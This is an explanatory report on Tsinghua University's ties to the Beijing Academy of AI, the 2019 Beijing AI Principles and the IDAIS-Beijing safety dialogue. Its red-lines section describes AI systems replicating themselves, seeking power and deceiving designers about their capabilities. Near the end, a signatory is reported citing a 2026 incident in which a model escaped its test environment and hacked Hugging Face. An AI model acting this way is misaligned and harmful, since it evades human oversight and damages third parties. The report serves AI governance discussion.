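# Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the 2019 Beijing AI Principles

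## What BAAI is, and in what sense Tsinghua helped to found it

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), known in Chinese as the Zhiyuan (智源) Institute, is a non-profit research institute that Beijing's city and district governments set up in November 2018. Tsinghua University, China's flagship university for science and technology, was one of its founding partners. In May 2019 BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles, fifteen principles for the research, use and governance of AI, and Tsinghua endorsed them. Tsinghua professors and BAAI's leaders later signed the same international statements on the dangers of advanced AI, including at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Both institutions also belong to a network of Chinese AI safety bodies that launched in February 2025.

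These ties differ in strength. A university can help found an institute without funding or running it, and a professor can work for the institute or sign a statement without committing the university to anything. The oldest tie is the founding, and published accounts consistently include Tsinghua in it but are vague about its duties.

### The launch

BAAI began as part of a city plan, the Zhiyuan Action Plan for AI, which Beijing issued on 14 November 2018, the same day it opened the institute. Xinhua, in *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018), reported that the national Ministry of Science and Technology and the municipal government guided the plan, and that the institute would build an open platform of AI services with Beijing universities and leading companies "taking part". Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*, a notice from Peking University,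 wrote that the science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor, Chen Jining, attended as witnesses. Beijing had already created two institutes of the same type, for brain research and for quantum information. Deng wrote that all three worked under the direction of the city and of Haidian, the district where Tsinghua and Peking University have their campuses.

Accounts differ slightly on who founded BAAI. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) credits the science ministry and the municipal government. Beijing Daily credits Haidian District and the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission, the city department that funds research. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) agrees with Beijing Daily and lists the ministry among the supporters. What is known of the funding fits the local account better. Huanqiu (2019), a Chinese news site, reports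 that at an event in April 2019 the commission's deputy director, Zhang Guanglian, put the commission's funding of BAAI at 340 million yuan over 2018 and 2019, about 51 million dollars at the time. Haidian had supplied offices and help with recruitment. The city still planned to seek the ministry's support for large national projects.

Huang Tiejun, who headed computer science at Peking University, became BAAI's first dean, responsible for running the institute day to day. The founding chairman was Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and former technology executive. Neither came to BAAI from Tsinghua. Huang has since become chairman and remains a professor at Peking University.

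Several separate bodies within Tsinghua matter to the later history. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, is dean of both the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, founded the Institute for AI Industry Research with Wei-Ying Ma in 2020, according to its *Research Team* page. Yang Liu is now its dean. Xue Lan directs the Institute for AI International Governance. The Center for International Security and Strategy is a foreign-policy think tank whose best-known figure is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Tsinghua announced her appointment as an adjunct professor on 31 October 2018, two weeks before BAAI opened. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who did most inside BAAI, belonged to an older unit, the Department of Computer Science and Technology.

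### What "founding partner" means

Governments set up and paid for BAAI, and Tsinghua was a founding partner in the sense that it is named among the institutions that supported or joined BAAI at its start. ChinAI lists it among the "leading academic and industry players" that supported BAAI. DigiChina writes of "backing" from some of Beijing's most influential institutions and names Tsinghua second, after Peking University. Huanqiu uses a weaker verb, saying that BAAI "brought together" (集合) Tsinghua and others. BAAI's description of itself on Tsinghua's careers site uses the strongest term, "founding members", but applies it to companies, universities and research institutes in general, without naming any.

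DigiChina's list also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, TikTok's owner ByteDance, the computer-vision company Megvii, the phone maker Xiaomi and Meituan-Dianping, which is best known for food delivery. The title presumably meant something similar for Tsinghua as it did for these other organizations.

The title would carry power only if it came with a duty to pay, a seat on BAAI's council or a vote, and none of these accounts links it to any of the three. BAAI does have a council, since Zhang Hongjiang's Chinese title (理事长) means "council chair". A charter or a list of council members could show whether Tsinghua had a right to a seat. Without such a document, the safest reading is that Tsinghua contributed its name and its people. The known money came from the city, and much of it was meant for researchers who already had jobs elsewhere.

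Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), a report on BAAI's first annual conference that October, names the Tsinghua professor Zhang Bo as chair of a seven-member academic advisory committee. The other members included Gao Wen of Peking University, the Turing Award winner John Hopcroft and Michael Jordan of Berkeley. Zhang Bo's position shows the standing of Tsinghua's senior scientists at BAAI, but the committee was advisory, and his place on it is not evidence that the university had a reserved seat.

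### How the money reached the universities

The main channel was the BAAI Scholars programme, which the institute announced in April 2019. It had four grades: chief scientists, research project managers, established researchers and young scientists. BAAI planned to support 100 people a year until 2021, giving each more than 500,000 yuan (about 74,800 dollars) a year, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). Scholars received the money as a lump sum, without the itemised budgets of ordinary state grants, and chose their own technical direction, staff and spending. DigiChina reports that Huang spoke of one limit on this freedom, a "negative list" of excluded projects, which BAAI did not publish.

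By the end of October 2019, BAAI had chosen 69 scholars. At the announced minimum per scholar, they would have cost about 35 million yuan a year, and the full 300 about 150 million. The programme was therefore a large commitment even compared with the city's 340 million.

A Tsinghua professor could hold a BAAI grant without giving up any part of the Tsinghua post. Of the first 65 scholars BAAI funded, DigiChina found four in the private sector and 61 in universities and research institutions. Three years after BAAI's founding, Beijing Daily counted 94 scholars, whom it described as part-time, and more than 160 full-time staff. It is harder to establish how many Tsinghua professors held grants, because DigiChina sorted the 65 by seniority and sector, not by university. Tsinghua probably had a substantial share, given its size in the field, but that is a guess.

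BAAI took a similar approach to its joint laboratories. Under the plan Tang Jie presented at the April event, the institution that carried out the work would own all results produced with a joint laboratory's money and resources. Huanqiu noted that most joint laboratories in China divided ownership differently. Six months later, Huang said BAAI's general approach left the rights and interests of existing universities, institutes and companies intact.

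This made BAAI an undemanding partner, since it paid and let the partner keep the result. But both laboratories that existed by October 2019 were with companies, one with Megvii and the other with the online retailer JD.com, so the rule is better evidence of how BAAI dealt with its partners in general than of any benefit to Tsinghua.

### Tang Jie, Wu Dao and Zhipu AI

Tang Jie is the clearest example of the overlap between the two institutions. In April 2019 Tang was a professor at Tsinghua and a vice-president of BAAI. By October Tang was BAAI's academic vice-president and also headed its new Center for Open Data Research. Huanqiu's report on the October conference correctly gives Tang's BAAI title in the passage on the data centre and "Professor Tang Jie of Tsinghua University" in the passage on a panel discussion. Tang's post gave BAAI a senior manager from Tsinghua, but nothing in these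 accounts suggests that the university sent Tang there as its delegate.

The two roles met in Wu Dao, a family of large AI models that BAAI unveiled in 2021. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* describes Tang as the leader of the project and gives both of Tang's titles. The team had more than a hundred researchers from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In March 2021 it had four branches:

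- Wen Hui, which wrote poems and produced images and captions
- Wen Lan, which matched pictures with text after training on 650 million Chinese image-text pairs
- Wen Yuan, a Chinese language model
- Wen Su, which predicted the structures of very long proteins

A larger version of Wu Dao followed in June 2021, with 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It had ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 and was the largest such model in the world. The comparison somewhat favors Wu Dao, because its "mixture of experts" design passes each input through only some of the parameters, whereas GPT-3 used all of its parameters every time.

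BAAI and Tsinghua have each counted Wu Dao as their own project. Beijing Daily lists it among BAAI's major works, while Tsinghua presents it as a research feature about a Tsinghua professor and "Tang's Wu Dao team". Wu Dao is most fairly described as a BAAI project under a Tsinghua professor who was also a BAAI officer, with researchers from four institutions. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* (2026) credits BAAI and Tsinghua jointly with CPM, an earlier and much smaller model from 2020 that had 2.6 billion parameters and was the first large pre-trained model in China.

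*Beijing Rises as the “AI Capital”* reports that BAAI moved on from Wu Dao to a new series, Wujie, in June 2025. Several Chinese developers are building models of five to ten trillion parameters.

The company Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, by contrast, originated at Tsinghua. The Greek newspaper To Vima reported in 2026 that Tang spun the company out of a Tsinghua laboratory in 2019, a year after Beijing allowed researchers at universities and state institutes to start companies. Some of the early money came from a data-analytics platform that Tang already ran. Tsinghua also calls Zhipu a spin-off of the university, and says in its feature that Tang and the team created the company to further develop the uses of Wu Dao. This can be only partly right, because the company was about two years old when Wu Dao appeared.

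Still, BAAI had links to the company during its early growth. Tsinghua lists GLM (General Language Model), a method of training a model by having it fill in blanks in a text, among the technical advances under Wen Hui. Zhipu's own models are also called GLM, and the latest, GLM-5.3, came out in 2026. BAAI, Zhipu and the chatbot company Xiaoice together built Hua Zhibing, a "virtual student" based on Wu Dao, which Tsinghua's computer science department enrolled in June 2021. So work done at BAAI contributed to a company with Tsinghua roots. The terms are unclear from the accounts, and the joint-laboratory rule cannot be assumed to apply.

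Since then, the closer tie has been between Zhipu and Tsinghua. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and that same month co-hosted a frontier AI summit with Tsinghua in Beijing, where Tang spoke as Zhipu's founder.

### Ding's doubt

If the city supplied the money and the universities supplied the scientists, BAAI's own contribution is unclear. Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford and the writer of the ChinAI newsletter, questioned it in 2019. Ding's main example was Objects365, a set of labelled photographs for training computers to recognise objects, with 365 categories and more than 600,000 images in its first stage. Huang had presented it as a BAAI achievement and the largest dataset of its kind. But the paper that introduced it came from Megvii, whose chief scientist supervised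 the work, and listed BAAI as one of three funders. Ding supposed that the institute had brought "maybe just more funding or some sort of coordinating power", and suspected that much of the point was to impress officials. Ding also asked why Megvii and JD.com would not simply work with Tsinghua or another university.

The joint-laboratory rule explains part of what Ding saw. If BAAI leaves results with the institution that does the work, its successes will look like other people's papers. This answers the complaint about credit but not the complaint about substance. BAAI's publication figures do little to settle the latter, because Beijing Daily writes only that the institute "assisted in publishing" more than 1,470 papers in its first three years, and a funder could also say that of research it paid for.

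Wu Dao is a better answer. Ding mentioned coordination only as a lesser benefit, but large models need a great deal of it, along with money and computing power, and a single university department would have struggled to assemble more than a hundred researchers from four rival institutions. Ding and Xiao (2023) later reviewed 26 such models in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* and stressed how much they owed to collaboration between government, industry and universities. They treat bringing these groups together as important, though they don't retract Ding's earlier view. *Huang Tiejun* (2025), from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, summarises a 2025 interview in which Huang said that BAAI does "what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do".

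BAAI has also become more of a laboratory itself since Ding wrote. Ding's description suited the BAAI of 2019, a year-old funder with two corporate laboratories, but it no longer does. By 2021 the institute had its full-time team of more than 160, and it later built Emu3, a single model that interprets and generates images, text and video. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* reports that research based on Emu3 reached results comparable to those of the best specialised models. By March 2025 the US Commerce Department took the institute seriously enough to put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it.

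Even in 2019, Ding exempted BAAI's work on AI ethics and safety from the criticism. A separate research centre under Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, did that work and had released the Beijing AI Principles that May.

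## The Beijing AI Principles and what Tsinghua's endorsement meant

BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019, six months after its founding, and Tsinghua endorsed them the same day. The university endorsed them as an institution, whereas most of its dealings with BAAI ran through individual professors. The extent of Tsinghua's commitment depends on what the principles require and who wrote them.

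### The fifteen principles

BAAI's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* presents the text as "an initiative" in favour of the "healthy development" of AI. Each principle has a short title and one to three sentences of explanation. There are three groups:

- seven on research and development: Do Good, For Humanity, Be Responsible, Control Risks, Be Ethical, Be Diverse and Inclusive, Open and Share
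- three on use: Use Wisely and Properly, Informed-consent, Education and Training
- five on governance: Optimizing Employment, Harmony and Cooperation, Adaptation and Moderation, Subdivision and Implementation, Long-term Planning

Most of the principles would fit into a Western code of the same period. Under the principle "For Humanity", for example, AI should conform to human values, and developers should respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. MIT Technology Review found the principles "remarkably similar" to Western ones and took the mention of privacy and freedom as a sign that Chinese policy circles were surprisingly willing to discuss both.

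Some of the principles make specific recommendations. Open and Share encourages open AI platforms to prevent data monopolies. Informed-consent provides for people to withdraw their data or leave a service when something unexpected happens. Optimizing Employment advises caution about applications that could have "huge impacts" on jobs, and recommends looking for new kinds of work that draw on human strengths.

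### Safety, racing and superintelligence

Three of the fifteen principles bear directly on the dangers of advanced AI. Under the "Control Risks" principle, developers should keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of their systems to protect the data, the AI system itself and its surroundings. This is ordinary engineering advice that applies equally to a delivery robot and a very capable model. It sets no test that a system must pass and no level of risk at which developers should stop.

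The Harmony and Cooperation principle recommends cooperation across disciplines, organisations and countries, partly to "avoid malicious AI race". The drafters did not define "malicious", so the phrase could cover any contest for the lead in AI or only a hostile one. The narrow reading fits national policy better, since China already aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The same principle invokes a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". Danit Gal, a technology adviser to a United Nations panel, explained this phrase in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. It refers to the Chinese idea of harmony, in which forms of life evolve together without competing, and the drafters extended it to humans and machines.

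The Long-term Planning principle encourages continuous research on the risks of three kinds of future AI. Augmented intelligence usually means AI that extends human abilities, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans across the full range of intellectual work, and superintelligence would exceed them. The principle adds that "strategic designs should be considered" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature. The wording is weak, but few AI codes at the time mentioned these systems.

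The best evidence for that comes from the lead drafter, Zeng Yi. Five months earlier, in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) had compared 27 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other bodies. They chose keywords for ten topics, used a language model to add similar words, and checked which topics each text mentioned. Most of the 27 left out AGI and superintelligence. Gal called the Beijing text's combination of practical approach and long-term outlook unique among global principles. The long-term outlook alone was not unique, because at least one of the 27 covered all ten topics, including AGI and superintelligence.

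Zeng and colleagues ended with three recommendations: take safety more seriously, plan for AGI and superintelligence, and move from "human-centered" principles to "harmonious" ones. All three reappear in the Beijing text. Since Zeng led the work on both, the simplest explanation is that Zeng carried them over. The safety clauses are therefore good evidence of Zeng's concerns, but offer very little evidence of Tsinghua's beyond its willingness to endorse them.

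### Who drafted, who released and who endorsed

According to BAAI, Zeng led the drafting and development of the principles, and BAAI led their release. BAAI also says that Tsinghua, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (the Institute of Automation and the Institute of Computing Technology) and an industry alliance called AITISA endorsed them the same day. Endorsing here means that an institution put its name to the text, whether or not it helped write it.

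A signing evidently took place, because BAAI's page has a picture captioned "Signature on the Endorsement of the Beijing AI Principles". But neither BAAI nor the reports from Xinhua, China Daily and TechNode name the person who signed for Tsinghua, and the three reports don't mention a Tsinghua drafter either.

Tsinghua staff may still have had some say in the wording. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, traces the text to "a deliberation involving universities and companies" that BAAI led. Gal also describes a consultation with many parties. Tsinghua would have been an obvious university to ask because it was a founding partner of BAAI, but neither account lists the participants, so this is a guess.

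Other accounts gave Tsinghua a bigger part. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) reported that BAAI, the two universities, the two Academy institutes and an "AI industrial league" had "jointly unveiled" the principles. That wording is defensible, since all of them appeared at the launch, but readers could easily take it to mean joint authorship. On 5 June the law firm CMS, in *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), changed the phrase to "jointly issued". Packt Hub, a technology site, went further, writing that BAAI had developed the principles "in collaboration with" Tsinghua and the others. Neither gives any evidence for its stronger wording. BAAI's version deserves more trust, since BAAI was there and had no obvious reason to play down a famous university's help.

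Accounts of the role of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent changed in a similar way. Xinhua mentioned them only as members of the industrial league. Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* and TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, list the three companies as endorsers in their own right. BAAI lists the alliance and no company. Its list includes "e.g." and "etc.", so the companies may have signed separately, but BAAI would probably have named three of China's best-known technology companies if they had. Most likely the alliance signed and the companies did not sign separately, and an alliance's signature does not commit each of its members.

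Two smaller discrepancies concern the release date and Zeng's title. TechNode and several later writers date the release to 28 May, but Xinhua's report from Sunday 26 May puts the launch on the Saturday, and Zeng's slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (2020), also give 25 May. The later date may come from press coverage, since China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) appeared on 28 May, although it too dates the launch to 25 May. Xinhua also called Zeng "BAAI director", which could suggest that Zeng ran the whole institute and not just its ethics centre.

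### The national committee's eight principles

On 17 June 2019, a little over three weeks after the Beijing launch, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (the national governance committee) issued its own principles. The committee advises the science ministry. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) dates its founding to that February, while *Translation* (New America, 2019) dates it to March. Its eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

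The two texts are easy to confuse because they came out close together and share subjects and people. Xue Lan, then dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua, chaired the committee. The other six members included Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi, as well as Yin Qi of Megvii and Zhou Bowen of JD.com, whose companies had joint laboratories with BAAI by that October. At least four of the seven members therefore had some connection with BAAI, though Xue is not known to have had one.

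Both texts contain a clause on future, more powerful AI. The national text's clause comes at the end of the principle on agile governance. The table uses DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) for its English and the committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) for the Chinese.

| | Beijing AI Principles, Long-term Planning | National principles, agile governance |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI | "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence" | "increasingly advanced AI" |
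| Research | Encourage continuous research on potential risks | Continue to research and anticipate potential risks |
| Further action | Consider "strategic designs" | "ensure" a beneficial direction, by means left open |
| Who should benefit | Society and nature | Humanity (人类) in Chinese, "society" in the English translation |

The Beijing clause is more specific about the technology, while the national clause avoids the terms AGI and superintelligence. But the national clause's instructions to continue the research and ensure the result are firmer than the Beijing clause's "encouraged" and "considered". The two clauses look slightly more alike in English than in Chinese because the translators wrote "society" where the committee had written "humanity".

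Both texts also oppose monopolies over data and platforms, and both call for people to be able to revoke the use of their data. Unlike the Beijing Principles, the committee's text has no passages on employment or on a malicious race. It also differs in its principle of shared responsibility, which calls for a mechanism to hold developers and users accountable and opposes the use of AI for illegal activities.

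The similarity between the two texts does not establish that the committee borrowed from BAAI. The science minister said in May that the committee was already drafting, so the work on the two texts overlapped and ideas could have passed in either direction. Huang and Zeng could have brought the same views to both. Zeng's 2018 survey, which had support from a research centre under the science ministry, is another possible common source. The committee also collected suggestions online and consulted outside parties, and New America reports that the investor Kai-Fu Lee sent written recommendations. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the committee worked from the Beijing text.

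The national principles had more official standing than the Beijing ones. In 2021, MERICS described them as the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to then. The State Council, China's cabinet, had neither written nor endorsed the Beijing text. TechNode thought it very likely that the science ministry had approved that text for publication, but its only evidence was the ministry's backing of BAAI. Huanqiu reported that even at BAAI's own conference that October, the vice science minister Li Meng cited the national committee's principles as showing China's basic attitude to responsible AI.

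Tsinghua endorsed the Beijing AI Principles, but no Tsinghua professor is known to have helped draft them. Xue, a Tsinghua professor, chaired the committee that drafted the national text, which the university is not known to have endorsed. Xue's chairmanship is good evidence of a Tsinghua scholar's standing in Chinese AI policy, but not of Tsinghua's involvement in BAAI's principles.

### A promise without enforcement

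The main objection to the Beijing AI Principles is that they are not binding. They include no penalties or deadlines, and no one is assigned to check whether endorsers comply. Tsinghua could endorse them without changing any laboratory rules, and it would be hard to show later that it had violated them.

TechNode made this complaint in 2019, asking for "concrete and technical details" instead of agreeable sentiments. It also found the text hard to take seriously while the Chinese government was using AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. One of its examples was Alibaba, a member of the alliance behind the principles, which brought a smart-city system with 1,100 facial recognition cameras to Shanghai in the same month as the launch.

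MERICS was just as doubtful two years later. It accepted that many Chinese researchers and companies meant what they wrote about ethics, but found few procedures for putting it into practice. For example, Megvii had set up an ethics committee to oversee its principles, but one of the foreign members on the published list said he had never joined. MERICS also cautioned that "human rights" in the national principles did not imply acceptance of liberal democratic values. The same caution seems reasonable for the references to rights and freedoms in the Beijing text.

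The best reply to the criticism that the principles lack detail is that the drafters presented them as a beginning and expressly left the details to later documents. The Subdivision and Implementation principle proposes "more specific and detailed guidelines" for particular fields, and the Adaptation and Moderation principle recommends revising principles, policies and regulations as AI develops.

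Gal and MERICS go further and describe the principles as already practical and "action-oriented", which is too generous because the text lists goals without settling who must do what. It is better organised than many codes, and TechNode itself thought it had more substance than the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had published three days earlier. But a draft pledge on self-discipline, published by a different industry alliance on 31 May, shows that Chinese drafters could be firmer when they wished. Gal singles it out for proposing ethical reviews and supervision within the industry.

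Even an endorser that took the Control Risks principle very seriously would also have lacked mature tools for putting it into practice. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), co-written by BAAI's dean, Huang Tiejun, surveys Chinese work on training models without pooling private data, attacking models to find their weaknesses, and proving mathematically that models behave as intended. It describes most of this work as preliminary.

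### The more specific rules that followed

On 14 September 2020, BAAI produced a more specific text, its principles on AI for children. In *Beijing Consensus of Artificial Intelligence for Children*, Younas and Babadjanova count nineteen principles under four themes: values centred on children, children's rights, the responsibilities of developers, and governance. Zeng, who again spoke for the project, explained that general principles left plenty of room for work on particular fields and groups of people. This is close to the proposal in the 2019 principle on Subdivision and Implementation.

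BAAI's *Artificial Intelligence for Children* is more detailed. It says that children and their guardians should be able to refuse consent, erase data and revoke permissions, and that developers should tell children when they are dealing with a machine and give explanations that suit the child's age. It also recommends severe punishment for people who use AI to violate children's rights, although BAAI had no power to punish anyone and left this to future laws.

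This time two Tsinghua units, the Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance, endorsed the text, but the university as a whole did not. Foreign Policy News' *Artificial Intelligence for children* reported that they and other bodies had "jointly released" it, similar wording to that which had made Tsinghua's role unclear in 2019. BAAI, however, again lists them as endorsers. Its fifteen names also include Xiaomi, Megvii and other companies, alongside the industry alliance from 2019. BAAI was evidently willing to list companies that signed separately, which makes it less likely that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent did so the year before.

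Zeng also applied the concern for children to surveillance. In the 2020 slides, he treats facial and emotion recognition in classrooms as an abuse of AI that damages relations between pupils and teachers, and mentions cases in China, America and the European Union. He also says such technology might help against bullying. Zeng, the lead drafter, was therefore criticising a use of AI that existed in China, though this does not answer TechNode's complaint about state surveillance.

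The national committee followed with ethical norms on 25 September 2021. Its notice, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布*, lists six basic requirements, including fairness, privacy and keeping AI controllable. It also lists eighteen specific requirements for managing, developing, supplying and using AI. The norms apply to individuals as well as organisations. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS told the South China Morning Post that they were the first "specification" on AI ethics from the Chinese government, which had until then offered only high-level principles.

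These norms are better evidence for the general reply, that principles come first and details later, than for the influence of BAAI's text, because the committee wrote that it meant them to refine and implement its own eight principles of 2019. The norms were also still only guidance. A later draft of trial measures, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comes closer to the missing enforcement because it provides for ethics reviews of AI research and development. A university such as Tsinghua would have to take such a review more seriously than its signature of May 2019, because the signature let it decide for itself what the principles required.

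## Tsinghua and BAAI signatories at IDAIS-Beijing and the later dialogues

In May 2019 Tsinghua endorsed the Beijing AI Principles as a university. Its professors have since signed much stronger statements in their own names at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese, Western and other scientists that began in October 2023. BAAI's leaders signed several of the same statements, and BAAI helped host one of the meetings, IDAIS-Beijing, in March 2024.

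At IDAIS-Beijing, at least one person held posts at both Tsinghua and BAAI, people from each signed the same text, and one institution hosted while the other supplied participants. Of these connections, only a shared post ties the institutions to each other directly, and even that tie can be slight. People can sign the same text without having worked together, and attending a meeting creates no later obligation to the host.

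### The meeting in Beijing

IDAIS-Beijing, the second dialogue, took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace hotel in Beijing. The co-chairs were Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, according to *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024), a notice from Ya-Qin Zhang's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) at Tsinghua. On the first day, the participants discussed safety research and possible regulation, and agreed on a statement. On the second, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, had some reason to describe the reception warmly, because one of its projects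 helped to run the meeting.

The two accounts differ on who convened the meeting. AIR writes that it was initiated by the "Institute of Wisdom", a literal translation of BAAI's Chinese name, Zhiyuan. FAR.AI writes that its project, the Safe AI Forum, hosted the meeting in collaboration with BAAI. *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, agrees with FAR.AI. The accounts are compatible if BAAI proposed the Beijing meeting and the Safe AI Forum ran it as part of the series. AIR leaves out the Safe AI Forum and calls the event China's first high-level closed-door forum on AI security, which makes it sound more Chinese than it was. In either version, BAAI was at least a co-host. Tsinghua supplied participants, but neither account describes it as an organiser.

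### The five red lines

A red line is a behaviour or capability that, by agreement, no AI system should be allowed to have or show. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, and the signatories described the list as incomplete:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: AI systems should not have the ability to make copies of themselves, upgrade themselves or build other systems at least as capable unless people explicitly approve and help. A company could still use AI to develop better AI if people approved the work and took part in it.
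- Power seeking: no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The signatories did not define "unduly", which makes this the vaguest of the five.
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. "Substantially" implies a comparison with what the same people could do without the system.
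- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. Read literally, this leaves out a system that only helps a human hacker.
- Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. Without this rule, a dangerous system might pass every test by fooling the testers.

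The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit AI systems from having certain abilities, so a developer could in principle test for those abilities before releasing a system. Power seeking is prohibited as an action, and a system may not take such actions until people are using it.

To keep AI from crossing these lines, the signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Officials would know about the most advanced systems in their countries and could limit the spread of dangerous ones. National rules would follow a common global standard, and a country would have to pass an international audit of its rules to gain access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through rigorous testing or mathematical proofs. The signatories also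 asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

These proposals are far more demanding than the Beijing AI Principles but no more binding. Concordia AI points out that the statement did not commit Zhipu AI or ByteDance, two of the companies whose staff signed it, to any concrete safety measures. It did not commit Tsinghua or BAAI to any either. The signatories also set no thresholds for registration and acknowledged that scientists still had to develop methods for testing the red lines.

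### Counting the signatories

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the 24 signatories of the Beijing statement and their posts. It gives Tsinghua posts for Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, and BAAI posts for Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun (then chairman) and Wang Zhongyuan (director).

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, appears without an affiliation. It is reasonable to count her with Tsinghua because the university appointed her an adjunct professor in 2018 and its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) named her as its chair in 2019. Including her, Tsinghua had four signatories and BAAI had three, together making up seven of the 24 signatories and just over half of the 13 from China.

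Zhang Hongjiang is the only one of the seven with documented posts at both bodies, though the list of signatories doesn't show both. Tsinghua AIR, in its Chinese account of the first dialogue five months earlier, described him as an adviser to BAAI and a distinguished visiting professor at AIR. This is a weak link between the two institutions, because visiting professors usually have few duties and little say in how a university is run. The other six are linked only by having signed the same statement.

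A looser count would also include signatories with indirect or past ties to Tsinghua or BAAI. Zhang Peng signed as head of Zhipu AI, which came out of a Tsinghua laboratory. Tian Tian signed as head of the security company RealAI, whose chief scientist is Zhang Bo of Tsinghua. Zeng Yi signed as a scientist of the Chinese Academy of Sciences but had run BAAI's ethics centre in 2019. But a company's origins or a person's former post doesn't make someone a representative of either institution, and the field is so small that such a count would soon include most of the Chinese signatories.

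AIR reports that more than 30 experts took part in the Beijing meeting, so at least six did not sign. Kai-Fu Lee came on the second day and is not listed as a signatory. At the first dialogue, more than 20 people gathered and "some participants" signed, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

### What the signatories think

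Two signatories also evidently accepted the aim of the statements but doubted the figure for safety spending. Zhang Hongjiang signed statements in 2023 and 2024 that called for a third of AI research spending to go to safety. But according to Concordia AI, he asked for at least 10 or 15 percent in a round-table discussion that a Chinese media platform published in March 2024. He justified even this lower share by saying that AI could lead to human extinction, and he claimed that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95 percent of their research costs on safety. Ya-Qin Zhang has also supported a minimum below a third.

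Zhang Hongjiang has remained concerned. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026) reported that at a forum in Singapore in September 2026, he called for more effort on testing AI models and less on extending their capabilities. He pointed to an incident that July in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It worried him most that nobody had designed the model to do harm. He thought AI might already have crossed some red lines.

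He also argued that countries and companies cannot be trusted to restrain themselves and that they need international supervision. He expects supervising AI to be harder than nuclear control because satellites and seismic sensors can detect nuclear facilities and tests, while AI is software developed by companies all over the world. He concluded that "national interests must yield" when humanity's survival is at risk. By then he was a partner at a venture capital firm as well as BAAI's founding chairman, so his call for supervision went against the usual interests of an investor.

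Xue Lan is more concerned with how countries might agree. In March 2024 he proposed international rules for the gravest dangers, such as people losing control of AI, likening the rules to those for civil aviation safety. He suggested that national governments could handle more ordinary risks. He also called for a ban on military uses of AI. Concordia AI thought these remarks and Zhang Hongjiang's from the same month were probably the strongest either had made on AI safety.

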